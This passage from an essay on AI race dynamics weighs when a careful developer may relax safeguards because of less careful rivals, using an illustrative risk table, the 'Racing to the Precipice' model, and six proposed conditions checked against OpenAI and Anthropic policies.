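Defenders of the argument can reply that aggressors constantly abuse the plea of self-defence too, and that people who make it judge their own case. But some of these people are right, so courts hear the plea and ask how serious the threat was and whether the response was proportionate. Collective action problems are just as real. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer that holds back alone gets the worst result and does not change its rival's incentives.

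A company that holds back alone may also let someone worse take the lead. Whether holding back does more harm than racing depends on a few quantities, which the invented figures below illustrate. In this example, a careful company and a careless rival each hope to lead in a powerful technology, and whichever leads has some chance of causing a catastrophe.

| What happens | Chance that the careful company leads | Its risk if it leads | Rival's risk if it leads | Total risk |
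|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company does not race | 40% | 4% | 10% | 7.6% |
| It races, and the rival carries on as before | 70% | 6% | 10% | 7.2% |
| It races, and the rival hurries too | 70% | 6% | 13% | 8.1% |

The total is the sum of the companies' risks, each multiplied by that company's chance of leading. In the first row, 40 per cent of 4 is 1.6 and 60 per cent of 10 is 6, for a total of 7.6.

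Racing makes the careful company more dangerous whether or not the rival reacts, but it lowers the total risk if the rival does not react. Defenders of racing assume no reaction (the second row), and critics assume a reaction (the third). If the company is unsure whether the rival will react, it should race only if it puts the chance of a reaction below about 44 per cent. Even with no reaction, the benefit disappears if racing raises the company's chance of leading to only 60 per cent instead of 70, or if the company underestimates its own risk and the true figure is above about 6.6 per cent.

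The table also leaves out other ways to reduce risk. If the careful company persuaded its rival to adopt a better safeguard instead of racing, and this cut the rival's risk from 10 to 9 per cent, the total would be 7 per cent, which is lower than either result of racing. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to hurry should therefore compare hurrying with the best alternative, such as sharing safety methods or supporting a binding rule, not just with doing nothing.

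Companies that judge themselves safer than their rivals can all decide to race and so raise the risk for everyone. Suppose two companies are equally careful, with a risk of 7 per cent each, but each believes that its own risk is 4 per cent and the other's is 10. Each sees itself as the careful company in the table, expects no reaction from the other, and correctly calculates from its sincere beliefs that it should race. If hurrying adds two percentage points to each company's risk, the total rises from 7 to 9 per cent, whichever company leads.

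The critics are also right that the calculation sets no fixed limit on risk. The more dangerous the rival looks, the more risk the company can justify. If the rival's risk were 50 per cent, the total risk without racing would be 31.6 per cent. The careful company could then accept a risk of up to 23.7 per cent in its own model and still claim that racing made the world safer, provided the rival did not react.

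### A model of how rivals react

The outcome of the example depends on how rivals react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives some idea of what affects their reaction, using a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
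- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, or enmity, is 0 if the team does not mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

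A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety.

In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and it then faces an extra risk of ε. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With five teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

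When each team knows its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. When every team knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap between the best two. The leader can afford a safety level equal to that gap divided by *e*, and if it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. The formulas give these chances of disaster at maximum enmity:

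| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is in the middle row, where five teams are safer than two if skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

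In the model, knowing more about capabilities also increases the danger. Teams are safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. At maximum enmity, the risk is greatest when every team's capability is known to all, because a leader with a close follower can see that it has little room for caution. Developers today are probably closer to this case than to complete ignorance, since they can test one another's released models. Under the model, publishing figures like the training losses OpenAI released in November would increase the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, which the equilibrium leaves out.

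Lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster, often by a lot. With five teams that know nothing and a μ of 2, halving enmity (*e*) cuts that chance from 60 to 20 per cent. A company that tells its staff that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe raises *e* and so weakens its own reasons for caution.

In the model, a newcomer can also do harm without ever winning. Suppose enmity is at its maximum, every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.6 ahead of its nearest rival. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a new team then enters 0.2 behind the leader, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent.

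This happens because the newcomer would cut corners on safety if that let it win. If it had credibly promised complete safety, the leader could have ignored it, because a more capable team can beat a completely safe one without cutting corners itself. A careful company therefore puts less pressure on its rivals if they believe it will keep to its limits. A promise that the company can drop as soon as a rival gets close does not have this effect.

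Unlike these teams, real developers release many models instead of running one race, may care about safety for its own sake, and face laws that can punish carelessness. Every team in the model follows the same incentives, so none represents a company that is truly more careful than its rivals. The model therefore cannot show that such a company should stay out, but it suggests that the third row of the earlier table is a serious possibility.

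### What a limited version would have to state

The competitor argument, like a plea of self-defence, could be sound in a particular case. Outsiders could tell a sound use from an excuse only if the company stated six things before it acted.

1. The rival. The company should name a particular developer and model, and say what danger that model poses. "Competitors" or "China" could justify anything.
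2. The evidence. It should show that the rival's model is as capable in the dangerous field, lacks comparable protection and is available to the people the safeguard was meant to stop. It should also say how it expects the rival to react.
3. The safeguard it is giving up. The company should explain why the rival's model makes that particular one pointless.
4. A level of risk it will never accept, whatever rivals do.
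5. An end date, after which the safeguard returns unless the company makes the case again. Otherwise a temporary exception becomes the level from which the next company starts.
6. An outside check, by someone who can see the confidential evidence and publish a disagreement. A company should not be the only judge of whether it is more careful than its competitors.

The fixed limit on risk is the hardest to defend. In the example where the rival's risk is 50 per cent, a careful company that raced at a 10 per cent risk would reduce the total risk from 31.6 to 22 per cent, if the rival did not react. A limit of 5 per cent would forbid it from racing. Glover would probably object to such a limit, since he preferred weighing consequences to absolute prohibitions.

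The limit can also be defended by its consequences. Nobody can estimate such risks well enough to rely on the calculation, and a company that wants to race will tend to arrive at estimates that justify racing. The limit also makes the company less threatening to rivals if they believe it will keep to it, as the newcomer example shows. And if a company had good evidence that a rival was about to run a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, it should take that evidence to governments, because they can stop the rival and a faster launch cannot.

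Companies in a close race may say they cannot wait for an outside check. If so, they should keep the safeguard until the check is finished. The delay would matter only where the safeguard was itself doing harm, for example by blocking urgent defensive work, and a company could ask the reviewer to look at such a case first.

Existing policies meet only some of these conditions. OpenAI's competitor clause calls for evidence and a public announcement, but it sets no end date and requires no outside check. GovAI's researchers found that no framework explained how a company would prove its case. Under Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, the company has no duty to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless rival.

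OpenAI's hurried launch of GPT-4o would have failed the test because Google's conference did not make OpenAI's safety tests any less useful. Anthropic's temporary exception to its data retention rule comes closer to passing. Anthropic identified the safeguard and the customers affected, and the exception was to end when a replacement arrived. It did not name a rival or submit the exception to an outside reviewer, but a company could do both without revealing how its safeguards work.
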